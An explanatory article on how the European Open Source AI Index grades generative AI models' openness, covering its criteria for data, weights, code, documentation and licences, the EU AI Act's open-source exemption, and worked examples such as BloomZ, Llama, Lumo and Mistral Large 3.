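# How the European Open Source AI Index grades the openness of generative AI models

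## Why the index grades openness by degrees

The European Open Source AI Index is a public, non-profit database that records how open generative AI models are. These models produce text, images, sound or code. Many companies call their models open, and the index assesses that claim by grading each model as open, partial or closed on separate criteria, such as training code, training data and licence. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, founded the index. A small team of academics and community members maintains it at the university's Centre of Language and Speech Technology.

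The index grew out of Opening Up ChatGPT, an online table that went live in July 2023. According to Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), it was the first global openness index for language models that follow instructions, and it soon covered more than 50 models from over 25 providers. By then it was too large for most visitors, who wanted a recommendation for the classroom or a comparison of two particular models. The founders therefore launched the present site, with search, filters and written guides, on 24 February 2025. The number of criteria grew from 13 in 2023 to 15 at the launch. The edition of 27 August 2026 lists more than a hundred models. Radboud's Centre for Language Studies and the Dutch Research Council, the national science funder, pay for the index.

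### The parts of a model, and the trouble with "source"

Developers build a language model in a sequence of steps, and each step produces something they can publish or keep private. They write code to clean and prepare a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and more code to train the model on that text. Training produces the weights, the numbers a computer needs to run the model. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning then trains it further, on example requests and answers or on people's preferences between answers, to turn it into the end model that people use. The end model has its own weights, and the tuning data is separate from the original text.

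*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) sorts these products into datasets, code and weights, and treats documentation and licensing as attributes that any of the three can have. Documentation includes scientific papers, model cards (standard descriptions of a model's design, training and evaluation) and datasheets (standard descriptions of a dataset's collection and curation). A licence states what other people may do with a part, and one release can have several licences.

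The source of ordinary software is the text that programmers write, and anyone who has it can read the program, change it and build it again. For decades, it was enough to judge openness by whether that text came with a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the definition of open-source software. No single part of a language model does the same job as that text. The weights let people run the model, but no programmer wrote them and they do not show how the model was made. The training code is readable, but it cannot produce the model without the data and a great deal of computing power.

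Basdevant and colleagues ask whether the dataset or the finished model should count as the source, since people might prefer to modify the model. Their example of tainted data shows why the question is hard. If an item in the training data proves fraudulent, or a person withdraws consent to its use, there seems to be no simple way to remove it from the weights without retraining the whole system, so the data matters a great deal here. But a developer who only wants to adapt the model to a new task can start from the weights and may never open the original dataset.

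### Composite and gradient

The index's founders, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, argue in *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024) that the openness of these systems is composite, because each system has many parts that a developer can release separately. In their launch post, they compare openness to press freedom, which the World Press Freedom Index assesses from political, legal and social conditions, and contrast it with temperature, which is a single quantity. They also argue that openness is gradient, because each part can be open to a degree. For example, a company may release weights only to people who fill in a form, or describe only some of its datasets.

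If both points hold, a single label of "open" or "closed" leaves out most of what an assessor has found. Two models with the same label can differ in almost every other way.

When a test looks at one feature, companies know exactly which feature to supply. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse ask what would stop a provider from putting an OSI-approved licence on its weights, the part from which outsiders learn least, and collecting the benefits of open source while withholding everything else. Claiming credit for openness while withholding the parts that would allow scrutiny is called open-washing. A single test also gives lobbyists a single definition to try to influence. The index's founders cite fair-trade coffee as a precedent. It began as a grassroots movement to get farmers better terms, but within about a decade multinationals had turned it into a marketing tool, largely by weakening the standards.

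The founders see the same thing in AI in what they call "release by blogpost", where a company announces an "open source" model with a table of benchmark results but no paper for peer reviewers to examine. They believe this harms smaller projects, which lose funding and attention to the large firms, and researchers who find they cannot take apart a model advertised as open.

They also say that companies withhold data to escape legal scrutiny. This motive is an inference, since their evidence shows only what companies left out. They acknowledge that full documentation takes serious effort and that publishing data can bring commercial and legal risk. The argument for grading does not depend on the motive, because a missing dataset limits outsiders in the same way whatever the reason.

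### BloomZ and Llama 2

To demonstrate the method, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compared two end models on 14 criteria. They chose BloomZ, from a large research collaboration called the BigScience Workshop, and Llama 2, which Meta introduced as "the next generation of our open source large language model".

| Part | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | For training, tuning and running the model | Scripts for running it only |
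| Base training data | Documentation in great detail | A vague sentence about "publicly available sources" |
| Instruction-tuning data | A named and documented collection, xP3 | Over a million human comparisons, undisclosed |
| Weights of base and end model | Openly available | Available on request |
| Scientific papers | Several, some with peer review | One company preprint |
| Datasheet | Yes | No |
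| Licence | Apache 2.0 for code, Responsible AI Licence for weights | Meta's own Community Licence |

A test based only on whether people can obtain the weights would pass both BloomZ and Llama 2 and leave out every other criterion. Using the full set of criteria, the founders conclude that only BloomZ has a substantial claim to be open source. They class Llama 2 as at best an open-weight model, meaning that people can download its weights, whatever else its maker withholds.

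BloomZ is not fully open either. Neither team offers its model as a standard installable software package, and the Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) on BloomZ's weights permits sharing but forbids a list of harmful uses. Such a licence counts in a model's favour for the founders, but not under other definitions of open source.

### The survey of 2024

The same paper extends the comparison to 40 text generators and 6 image generators. The researchers searched the web for systems that their makers described as open, and graded them using only what the makers had published. They added OpenAI's ChatGPT and DALL-E as closed reference points. The models are now old, and the results show the field as it was in early 2024.

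Three text generators came close to full openness: OLMo Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI, BloomZ, and AmberChat from the LLM360 project. Roughly the bottom third offered little or nothing beyond their weights, and a few of these were barely more open than ChatGPT. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral ranked low, as did many from smaller developers who built on the big companies' models and inherited their gaps in openness. Training data was the weakest point, and most models in the bottom half came with only a generic phrase about it.

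Among the image generators, only Stable Diffusion stood out as open. The founders could cite a practical result of its openness, since outside researchers had audited the image datasets behind it and found legal problems and deeply troubling content.

The survey also showed roughly how much the number of models that look open depends on which single feature is used as the test. Almost half of the 40 text generators look open if the test is downloadable weights, but only a handful do if it is openness about instruction tuning, which many people regard as the secret of a good chatbot. This is probably the most useful result in the paper, since it holds even for a reader who disagrees with some of the individual grades.

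### What the label is worth in European law

The founders warned, while the EU's AI Act was still in draft, that it would put legal weight on the words "open source", and the final law does. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, current to 27 July 2026, gives providers of general-purpose models (models that can do a wide range of tasks) four duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training.

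Paragraph 2 exempts providers from the two documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, exempt providers based outside the EU also need not appoint a representative inside it, and nobody may charge for access to the model, or for using, changing or passing it on.

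Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Narrow safety restrictions can be acceptable if they are proportionate and do not discriminate. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

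A company can therefore earn the exemption without publishing its training code or datasets. Its model must have open weights, the right licence and adequate notes on its architecture and use, and must fall below the systemic-risk class. This is close to what the founders feared. The law still imposes some requirements on training data, because every company must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data. The Commission's stated reason is that an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the data, and the founders make the same point.

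### The case for a yes-or-no definition

Article 53 also shows why many people want a threshold. A provider either has to write the documentation or is exempt. Similarly, a public body that asks for open-source software in a tender has to accept or reject each bid.

OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes openness in technology, argues on principle that "Open Source is not a gradient, it is a binary." In its view, a system is open source only if people are free to use it, study it, modify it and distribute modified versions. It holds that each of these questions has a yes or no answer, and that talk of degrees invites companies to claim partial credit. Both sides say they are fighting open-washing, but they disagree about whether a strict threshold helps. OpenForum Europe thinks it excludes companies that falsely claim to be open, while the index's founders think it shows those companies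 how little they need to do to qualify.

The Open Source Initiative drew such a line on 28 October 2024 with *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, which is much stricter than a test of weights alone. The definition requires the code that prepared the data, the code that trained the model, the resulting weights, and all the training data that the developer may legally share. If other data is public or for sale, the developer must say where to get it. If the data cannot be shared at all, as with medical records, the developer must describe it in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could assemble an equivalent dataset from its own patients.

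The Initiative made this concession because requiring developers to release every dataset would limit open-source AI to systems that can be trained on fully open data, which it thinks would be a tiny niche. Volunteers who helped draft the definition had also judged the code for training and data processing to be more important than the data itself for modifying a system.

Open Future's analysis, *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), welcomes a clear statement of what is not open source AI but calls the data requirements contentious. In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) still describe the disagreement over data as unresolved.

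When volunteers tried the definition on real models, OLMo and Amber passed and Llama 2 failed, much as in the founders' survey. BLOOM, the base model behind BloomZ, did not pass, though the Initiative says it probably would with different legal terms. One of the most open families in the survey therefore falls short because of its licence, despite everything its makers disclosed. Whether that is a fault in the definition depends on how much one objects to a ban on harmful uses. The Initiative reviews only legal documents and does not certify individual models, so somebody else has to inspect each release and decide whether it meets the definition.

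### What users want from an open model

People who run models on their own computers often have different priorities. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments written between March 2023 and January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for such users. Some members were purists, but they disagreed about what developers should release. One camp wanted code, data and weights so that anyone could rebuild the model, while another thought the code for running it was enough. Members whom the researchers call pragmatists judged a release by what they could do with it on the hardware they had. One called the source of a language model "economically useless" compared with its weights. Another, who could not afford to retrain anything, credited Meta with keeping to the spirit of open source.

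One forum of enthusiasts does not represent all users, and a single researcher did the coding. Still, the finding shows a limit to what the index is useful for. A model with poor grades for data and documentation may be what a hobbyist needs, while a very open one may run badly on a laptop. The criteria mostly measure what outsiders can inspect, which matters more to scientists, auditors and regulators.

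### Drawing a line from graded evidence

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that regulators will sometimes need a cut-off, and their paper offers a way to set one. Assessors first grade each criterion. A regulator can then add up the grades and set a minimum score, or give extra weight to the criteria that matter for its purpose, such as training data. The order is important because nobody can recover the grades from a yes-or-no verdict.

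This answers the complaint that grading is useless to the law. It does not quite answer OpenForum Europe, which considers each of the freedoms indispensable. If the law required only a minimum total score, a model with a thorough datasheet and a good paper could pass even if its licence prevented people from modifying it. A regulator who shares that concern would also have to require an open grade on the licence, which the same table allows. Lobbyists would press for a low cut-off, and the founders expect companies to argue that the criteria that are easiest to meet should count most. But when the grades are public, anyone can check which models would pass a proposed cut-off.

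## Selecting a model and grading its code, data and weights

An assessor first decides whether a model belongs in the index, based on what its maker claims. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Main database of generative AI systems*, the guide to its data files, the index aims to include any instruction-tuned generative model whose maker describes or markets it as "open" or "open source". The claim can also be implicit, as with DeepHermes, which the index's May 2025 data description says qualifies because of its position among open models.

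The team finds candidates through users' suggestions, public leaderboards and the most-liked models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. After listing a model from an organisation, the team watches that organisation's pages for new models.

### Versions and derivatives

Most makers release a model in several sizes and update it often. The assessor takes the most recent version and grades the largest size. The team admits that this loses detail, because the sizes in a family can differ in base model, licence or openness. The grades may therefore not apply to a smaller model that someone runs on a laptop. The team also does not always limit itself to the most recent version. The European Open Source AI Index list of 27 August 2026 has separate rows for Llama 2, 3, 3.1, 3.3 and 4, so it helps to check the exact model name in an entry before reading its grades.

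Many developers adapt somebody else's model, and the index leaves out many of the results. Blankvoort (2025), who works on the index, gives several reasons. Some models mainly demonstrate a tuning dataset. Others are existing models adapted to different hardware or a different architecture, such as Amazon's FalconLite. The team also skips most merges, which combine two existing models, because it thinks developers have mainly used them to climb leaderboards. It also leaves out models with too little "index-relevant innovation", such as Flan-T5, which improves on Google's T5 but is otherwise much like it.

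That last ground requires judgement, and the others are not firm rules. Blankvoort gives the Airoboros models as an example of the dataset-led kind that the index omits, yet the August 2026 list includes Airoboros. A model's absence from the index is therefore not evidence of how open it is.

### Evidence and review

Each model has its own text file. For every criterion, the assessor enters a grade, a link to the evidence and a note explaining the grade, or leaves the grade blank if the criterion does not apply.

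In their 2024 survey, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accepted only information from the models' makers, typically official documentation, a preprint or source code. Under that rule, a journalist's report or an outsider's reconstruction of a training set cannot raise a grade, so a grade may reflect less than what people know about the model.

Anyone can propose an entry. The index keeps its files on GitHub, a site for sharing and editing code, and uses GitHub "issues" to track the models it still has to add. Under the index's *Contribution Guidelines*, a contributor checks that nobody has listed the model or started work on it, fills in every criterion with links to sources, and submits the file as a pull request (a proposed change to the database). The maintainers can ask for edits before they accept it. In the 2024 paper, the founders also describe separate roles for contributors and reviewers,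 with a domain expert reviewing each contribution before publication.

Outsiders seem to suggest models more often than they grade them. In a 2025 snapshot of the repository, nine people had opened issues, but the listed pull requests came from Dingemanse, Liesenfeld and Blankvoort.

### Lumo and the question of what to grade

Lumo is a chatbot that the Swiss privacy company Proton launched in July 2025. Proton advertised it as open source, so it qualified for the index. On 29 August, Dingemanse (2025) called it the least open "open" AI assistant that the index had added. In the index's *Lumo AI* entry from that week, the assessors recorded no training data, weights or training code. Proton's website linked to some code, but it was for Lumo's web app. The assessors found a trace of Mistral 7B, an older open-weight model, in that code but did not count it as disclosure.

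Proton replied on Bluesky that "Lumo isn't a model; it uses open models" and pointed to its privacy policy, which listed OLMo 2 32B, OpenHands 32B, and Mistral's Nemo and Small 3. The technology news site Notebookcheck listed the same four models in its report on Lumo's launch and explained that Lumo sends each query to the model best suited to it. If Proton is right, there is no single Lumo model whose weights it could publish.

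Dingemanse answered on 1 September that users still could not tell which model was handling their question. Proton had published neither its routing method nor its system prompt, the standing instructions that a service gives a model. He argued that a service built on several models can be no more open than the least open of them, and that Lumo was even less open because Proton had added undisclosed optimisation steps. He left the grades unchanged and invited Proton to submit documentation. He also acknowledged that Lumo might not be enough of a unified system to include. Lumo was still ranked last in August 2026.

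Dingemanse's criticism of Proton's advertising is well supported, since the company called an assistant open source after publishing only the code of its apps. The closed grades for weights are harder to defend. People can download all four of the named models, so even the least open would earn a better grade. The closed grades are right only if Proton altered the models enough that its assistant no longer runs on the public weights, and Dingemanse could not show this because Proton had not documented what it did. The grade definitions assume one end model, so when an assessor cannot identify one, leaving the service out is probably more accurate than marking every criterion closed.

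### The five availability criteria

The index groups five criteria under the heading of availability. The table gives the current definitions in short form.

| Criterion | Open | Partial | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model data | All data sources are open for inspection or shared | Some are | None are |
| End model data | All data sources are open for inspection or shared | Some are | None are |
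| Base model weights | Shared | Not fully shared | Not shared |
| End model weights | Shared | Not fully shared | Not shared |
| Training code | All code for processing data, training and tuning | Some code | No code |

The partial grade covers a wide range. A maker that releases nineteen of its twenty datasets receives the same grade as a maker that releases one of twenty, and only the note shows the difference.

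### Base model data and end model data

For **base model data**, the assessor looks for the sources of the text used in the first training. The difficulty is deciding whether a maker must release the text or only list its sources. If a company lists every website it collected text from but does not release the text, an outsider can check whether a particular newspaper is on the list. But they cannot search the text for personal details or repeat the training, because the websites have since changed and the company filtered what it collected.

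The index's wording does not settle how to grade such a company. Its guiding question is whether the sources are "comprehensively documented and made available", which requires both documentation and access. An open grade requires all sources to be "open for inspection or shared", and a generous assessor could count a complete list as open for inspection. The 2024 definition referred to the training data itself, but the current one refers to data sources, which makes the generous reading easier. Anyone relying on an open grade for data can follow the link to see whether it leads to a dataset or to a description of one.

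Liesenfeld and Dingemanse concede that their assessment of data is "relatively superficial". Even the makers of the most open models in their survey described their data without sharing it directly, in some cases because of licensing restrictions. They often gave little detail about how they had cleaned the data and fed it into training. Large collections are also hard to trace because makers combine and edit them, and some makers train their models in stages or add data from users' conversations.

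The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires. Its method, which Blankvoort helped to write, gives an idea of how much a fuller assessment would involve. AIAL's *Methodology* divides the assessment of one summary into 242 questions, with separate sections for public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites and user data. The questions are about how well the summary describes the data, so a company could do well on them without sharing any data. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that the researchers found 80 summaries and lists 46 models for which they found none.

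Some data should not be public at all. The founders give the example of a dataset containing child sexual abuse material, which would do harm if released before anyone had checked it. They think assessors should examine such data in private, but that companies releasing finished products still owe full disclosure and cannot avoid it with vague appeals to safety. Private inspection does not count towards the grades, so a company that let independent auditors inspect everything but published nothing would still get a closed grade.

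**End model data** covers the material used for instruction tuning. Assessors grade it separately from base model data because different people often supply the two. For example, a doctoral student built the code generator CodeUp on Meta's Llama 3. In a copy of the European Open Source AI Index's database, the *CodeUp.yaml* record lists base model data as closed because Meta described its data only in the vaguest terms. It lists end model data as open and links to three tuning datasets on Hugging Face.

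It is hard to know whether the list is complete, because tuning can involve several rounds and a maker may publish the examples from one without mentioning another. In the 2024 version, the founders told assessors to look at any additional fine-tuning steps. An assessor who finds one public dataset should therefore check the maker's account of the whole process before giving an open grade.

### Base model weights and end model weights

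Weights are easier to grade, because the grader only has to check whether a download link works. When **base model weights** get a partial grade, it is usually because access to them is restricted. CodeUp's base weights are graded partial because Meta asks people to request access and accept a consent form before they download Llama 3. The student who built CodeUp had no control over this, but the entry for a derivative model also covers the models it was built from.

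The rule itself has changed. In 2024, an open grade for base weights required the maker to share the weights and also to open its training procedure fully to inspection. By May 2025 the index had dropped the second condition. The two versions give different results in two situations:

- A maker releases the weights but says nothing about training. The 2024 rule gives partial, and the later rule gives open.
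- A maker publishes its training procedure but withholds the weights. The 2024 wording gives partial, and the later rule gives closed.

The later rule is clearer and easier to apply. Other criteria already cover training code and documentation, so the old rule penalised a secretive maker more than once for the same omission. But the change helps the companies that the founders criticise, those that publish their weights and little else. Base-weights grades from the 2024 survey are also not comparable with current ones, because a model could have moved from partial to open without its maker releasing anything new.

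**End model weights** never had the extra condition. The assessor checks whether people can obtain the weights of the tuned model, and grades restrictions on their use under the licence criterion. The reason for a grade can still be hard to work out. CodeUp's end weights have a partial grade, but the note reads only "Model available on HuggingFace", which would normally support an open grade. There may have been a good reason, such as an incomplete upload, but the note doesn't give one.

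### Training code

To earn an open grade for **training code**, a maker has to publish the code for the whole process, from preparing the data to training and tuning. A partial grade requires "some source code". Most companies publish some code, but many release a short program that loads the finished weights and runs the model, and it is hard to decide whether this counts.

Code for running a model probably should not earn credit under this criterion, which concerns how the model was made, because it reveals almost nothing about that. The founders took this view of the scripts that Meta shared for Llama 2. The CodeUp record is less clear. It has a partial grade, and the note mentions both "minimal code" from Meta and "some code" from the student, so it is uncertain whether Meta's code alone would have earned that grade. An assessor can avoid this ambiguity by stating in the note which steps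 the published code covers.

### When there is no separate base model

Some makers train a model in one process, without a separate base model. The index then copies the grades for end model data and end model weights into the two base model criteria, a practice its guide calls mirroring. The same evidence therefore counts twice in the model's total score, so a single dataset earns two open grades if it is released and two closed grades if it is withheld.

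The file format also lets an assessor leave a criterion blank when it does not apply, but mirroring gives every model the same number of grades. For data, the *Openness Index Methodology* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, instead scores the data from the first training and from later tuning separately and then averages the scores, so two identical scores have no more effect than one.

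Mirroring is appropriate only when there is no base model. Several rows in the August 2026 list, including those for xAI's Grok 2 and Alibaba's Qwen, give the base model as "unknown" or "unspecified". If a maker has a base model but will not identify it, copying the end model's grades would credit the maker for undisclosed weights or data.

### Mistral Large 3

The French company Mistral AI released Mistral Large 3, the largest model in its Mistral 3 family, in December 2025. The 9 April 2026 version of the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry has short notes on all five criteria. The grades below come from applying the current definitions to those notes.

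| Criterion | Evidence in the entry | Grade that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Base model data | No information on pretraining data | Closed |
| End model data | No information on fine-tuning data | Closed |
| Base model weights | Download page on Hugging Face | Open |
| End model weights | Separate download page on Hugging Face | Open |
| Training code | None found | Closed |

Mistral has a separate base model, so neither weights grade mirrors the other, and each has its own link. Under the 2024 rule, the base weights would have received only a partial grade because Mistral does not disclose how it trained them.

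The company's own statements support the closed grades. Mistral AI tells customers on its help pages that it does not disclose its training datasets and that its "training logic" is proprietary, to protect its intellectual property and the quality of its models. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, a separate assessment by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, similarly gave the company zero on disclosure of how it crawls the web for training data.

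The note "no information" is a little too strong, however. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that Mistral's technical documentation for the new models had a section on training data, though with far less detail than the EU's template requires. Mistral also published a data summary for a smaller model in the family, which AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* rates at about 58% for transparency. That summary has no list of crawled websites and no full list of the large public datasets. Closed still looks like the right grade for Mistral Large 3, because neither document gives outsiders the data or describes the sources in enough detail to inspect them. A better note would mention what Mistral published and explain why it falls short.

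Liesenfeld (2025) criticised the release on the day it came out, arguing that without documented data nobody can truly evaluate the model's performance or test whether it complies with the law. Several notes and links in an earlier version of the index's *Mistral Large 3* entry, generated on 26 December 2025, still came from Mistral 7B, a much smaller and older model. The note on end model data quoted "publicly available conversation datasets" from the older model's page, and the note on training code referred to a program for running "our 7B model". The entry's release date was also wrong by ten months.

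By April the team had replaced all of this, but the new link for the model card mistakenly led to a model from MiniMax, a different company. In December, a reader would have had no reason to suspect a problem from the grades alone, but would have seen immediately on following the links that they led to the wrong model.

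## Grading documentation, access and licences

Six further criteria cover what a maker has written about its model. This documentation matters even when the code and data are public, because unexplained training scripts are of little use to anyone except the people who wrote them. The definitions below are shortened from the 2025 readme of the European Open Source AI Index. If a maker has published nothing that fits a criterion, it gets a closed grade for that criterion.

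| Criterion | Open | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Code documentation | Comprehensive, for all components | For some components, but not every step of training and tuning |
| Hardware architecture | Full account of the system architecture and training setup | Partial account |
| Preprint | Archived report on all major parts, including data processing, training and tuning | Archived report on some parts |
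| Paper | Peer-reviewed publication on all parts | Peer-reviewed publication on some parts |
| Model card | Comprehensive on architecture, training, tuning and evaluation | Partial on these |
| Datasheet | Comprehensive on data collection and curation, in a set format | Partial on these |

### Code documentation and hardware architecture

For **code documentation**, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse asked in 2024 whether the maker's notes were detailed enough for others to replicate, extend or modify the code. Under the later wording, an undocumented step counts against the maker even if it has not released the code for that step, so a company that releases only one small program cannot earn an open grade by documenting it well.

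The line between partial and closed is less clear. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 4* entry of September 2025, Meta published code only for the model's architecture and for running it, and documented some of the files. That fits the definition of partial. But the founders recorded no code documentation for Llama 2, saying that Meta had not released the source code, although it had shared scripts for running that model too.

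The readme's guiding question for **hardware architecture** concerns the hardware that the maker used to process data and train the model, but the grade definitions refer to "system architecture and model training setup". The 2024 version was broader still and included speed, energy consumption and environmental impact. Assessors seem to look mainly for a description of the model's own design. The note for Llama 4, for example, reads "Architecture described in model card" and does not mention hardware. An open grade therefore doesn't guarantee that the maker has disclosed how many chips or how much electricity it used.

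### Preprint and paper

A **preprint** is a paper that researchers post in a public archive without waiting for peer review. The 2024 definition required a durable publication with a permanent identifier, which excludes blog posts because a company can rewrite or delete them. For Llama 4, the assessors found a general introduction on Meta's website but no preprint.

The **paper** criterion requires the same coverage in a peer-reviewed publication. The European Open Source AI Index's *BLOOMZ* entry of August 2025 links to preprints on both the base model and the tuned model, which support an open grade by the definitions. The peer-reviewed paper in the entry supports only a partial grade because it describes just the tuning.

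A single technical report can count towards several criteria. One of BloomZ's preprints is also the main evidence for its architecture grade, and a preprint that passes peer review counts again as a paper. A maker that publishes no report can lose marks for preprint, architecture and paper.

A maker can post a preprint on the day of release, but peer review takes months, so a new model will usually start with a poor grade for its paper, however good its documentation is. According to the readme, the team may update both entries "in due course". Until then, a laboratory whose paper is under review gets the same grade as a company that does not plan to submit one.

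The criterion is still worth keeping because peer reviewers can ask for details that makers leave out of their own reports. In the 2024 survey, the founders found that peer-reviewed papers had become rare, and that makers' technical reports tended to focus on performance and neglect architecture and training data. But anyone comparing a model from last month with one from 2023 should give the paper grade less weight, since part of the difference is due to age.

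### Model card and datasheet

A good preprint contains most of the facts in a **model card**, so the card mainly helps people who would not read a long technical report. Makers often keep the card short and link to other documents for details. The founders seem to accept such cards as comprehensive, since they praised BloomZ's cards for their extensive cross-references.

The index's definition of a good model card does not mention training data. In the Llama 4 entry, the assessors wrote that the card "provides the requisite information", yet all they could quote about the base model's data was a brief description of public and licensed material, and information from Meta's products, including Facebook and Instagram posts.

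The **datasheet** criterion covers that gap. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, introduced the format, a list of questions about a dataset's purpose, collection, contents and suitable uses. A maker can answer these questions even about data it cannot release, so a model graded closed for data could still be graded open for its datasheet. Llama 4 has no datasheet.

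In 2024, any comprehensive account of collection and curation was enough for an open grade. The later rule also requires the maker to follow the standard in the 2021 paper. It is hard to tell whether assessors check this. The BloomZ note cites only a "dataset card" on Hugging Face, and the linked page covers just the tuning data, not the much larger collection used to train the base model.

### The documentation of Olmo 3.1

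The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3.1 in December 2025. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry of 9 April 2026 covers the Olmo-3.1-32B-Think version, and almost all of its notes on documentation are favourable.

For code documentation, the entry links to two repositories, which the assessors call "well-described, commented and documented". The preprint dates from the same month as the model, and according to the note it covers the data, training process, architecture and evaluation in impressive detail. The model card gives a broad overview and links to the full details. All three notes support open grades, provided that a model card may link to details instead of containing them.

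The evidence for hardware architecture is weaker. The note says that the maker documented the architecture "in requisite detail", but it links to a 2024 conference paper, which cannot describe how the institute trained a model it released at the end of 2025. The grade may well be right, because the new preprint covers architecture and training. The assessors should have linked to the preprint instead.

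For the datasheet, the entry links to nine dataset pages, three for the base model and six for tuning. This is far more thorough than the evidence for end model data, which is a single link. However, three of the six tuning datasets have names that refer to a 7B "Instruct" model, not the entry's 32B "Think" model.

The note on the paper reads "Conference paper published in COLM 2025. More under review?" COLM, a conference on language modelling, met in October 2025, two months before Olmo 3.1 came out, so the paper must be about an earlier model in the family. It can support a partial grade if the two models share components, but on a strict reading the grade should be closed, because the entry contains no peer-reviewed paper on Olmo 3.1. The question mark suggests that the assessor did not know whether one was under review.

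This problem will probably recur because the index updates each entry to the latest version of a model. By the time a paper passes peer review, the entry may cover a newer version than the one the paper describes. A developer that publishes in peer-reviewed venues but releases a new model every year might never have a peer-reviewed paper on the model in its entry.

### Image generators in 2024

Most image generators have no instruction-tuning step, so in their 2024 survey the founders replaced the two criteria for tuning data and tuned weights with watermarking and prompt moderation. Watermarking adds a hidden signal that identifies an image as synthetic, and prompt moderation blocks certain requests, usually by matching them against lists of words.

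Both criteria measured disclosure. A maker could earn an open grade for watermarking by stating that its model had none, but got a closed grade if it did not mention the subject. The index's August 2026 list shows a single set of criteria for text, image, code, video and audio models, which includes neither of these two.

### Package and API

Until early 2026, the index also graded two ways of accessing a model. A model earned an open grade for **package** if people could install it from a software repository such as the Python Package Index, where programmers download ready-made components. The grade was partial if the maker offered code for users or a web interface but no versioned package, and closed if it offered none of these.

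An **API** (application programming interface) lets software send requests to a model that runs on somebody else's computers. A model got an open grade if access to its API was unrestricted apart from security measures, a partial grade if the API was commercial or restricted, and a closed grade if it had no API. In June 2025, the European Open Source AI Index site listed this criterion as "API and Meta Prompts", because assessors could also use it to record a model's standing instructions. The grade definitions did not mention these instructions, so disclosing them did not improve a model's grade.

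The results had little to do with how much a maker disclosed. BloomZ had no package, and its API was "currently paused" in August 2025. Llama 4 was available through Ollama, another company's program that downloads models and runs them on a user's own computer. If Ollama's library counts as a software repository, Llama 4 would have scored open on package because of that company's work, while BloomZ scored closed. Meta's own API was not available in the EU, so it is hard to tell from the definitions how a European index should grade it.

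Pages that the site generated on 26 December 2025 still list both criteria. From 9 April 2026, only licences remain under access, which leaves 12 criteria, compared with 14 in the founding paper. The maintainers do not appear to have given a reason, and the index's *News overview* of 10 March 2026 has no post about the change. Under the contribution guidelines of 9 April, contributors must cover every dimension in the readme, and the August 2025 readme still defines both criteria. The index's guide to BloomZ and Llama, in a version generated on 27 August 2026, also still refers to "the 14 dimensions by which we judge model openness".

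The change is easy to defend because hosted access lets people use a model without learning anything about how its maker built it. Under the old definitions, a company that kept its weights, data and code secret could earn a partial grade just by selling access. The company can also withdraw that access. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse give the example of OpenAI's davinci models, which many research teams relied on until the company retired them, putting the reproducibility of a large amount of scientific work at risk.

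Still, few people own hardware that can run the largest models, so an API may be the only way for most people to test how those models behave. Artificial Analysis's openness index treats API access differently. It gives three points for access to open weights and up to two for an API when the weights are closed, so a maker that publishes its weights loses no points for not running an API.

Removing the API criterion also left the index with no place to record a model's standing instructions, which can strongly affect how a chatbot answers. In 2024 the founders complained that makers shared little about these instructions. The maintainers could easily add a separate criterion for them, which would fit the index's purpose better than the API criterion did.

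### Licences

Under the founders' 2024 criteria, a system earned an open grade if OSI-approved licences or Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) covered it fully, and a partial grade if they covered only part of it. The founders thought an OSI-approved licence might suit systems with minimal risk, and a RAIL might suit the rest. When a system had several licences, the assessor based the grade on the most restrictive one.

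The instruction to grade by the most restrictive licence can conflict with the definition of partial. If a company put an OSI-approved licence on its code and a restrictive one of its own on its weights, that instruction would give a closed grade, but the definition would give a partial one because the OSI-approved licence covers part of the system.

By 2025 the rule had changed. RAILs no longer count, and the OSI-approved licence has to cover the whole project, "including all data sources and training pipeline code". A licence that covers only some parts, such as the weights, earns a partial grade. The rule no longer includes the instruction about the most restrictive licence.

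BloomZ, which has Apache 2.0 on its code and a RAIL on its weights, drops from open to partial under the new rule. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the BigScience community chose which uses to forbid partly because of the model's technical limits and partly for ethical and legal reasons. A project licensed only under a RAIL would drop from open to closed. The rule affects image generators most, since in the 2024 survey they often used RAILs, while text generators mostly used licences such as Apache 2.0.

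The new rule brings the index into line with the Open Source Initiative, whose definition BLOOM also failed because of its licence. It also simplifies grading, because an assessor can look a licence up in a list. But it treats very different restrictions alike. BloomZ's RAIL requires users who publish generated text to say clearly that a machine wrote it. Meta's licence for Llama 2 only forbids users to claim that a human wrote it, which is much easier to comply with. Neither licence now earns any credit, so readers who care about the difference have to read the licences.

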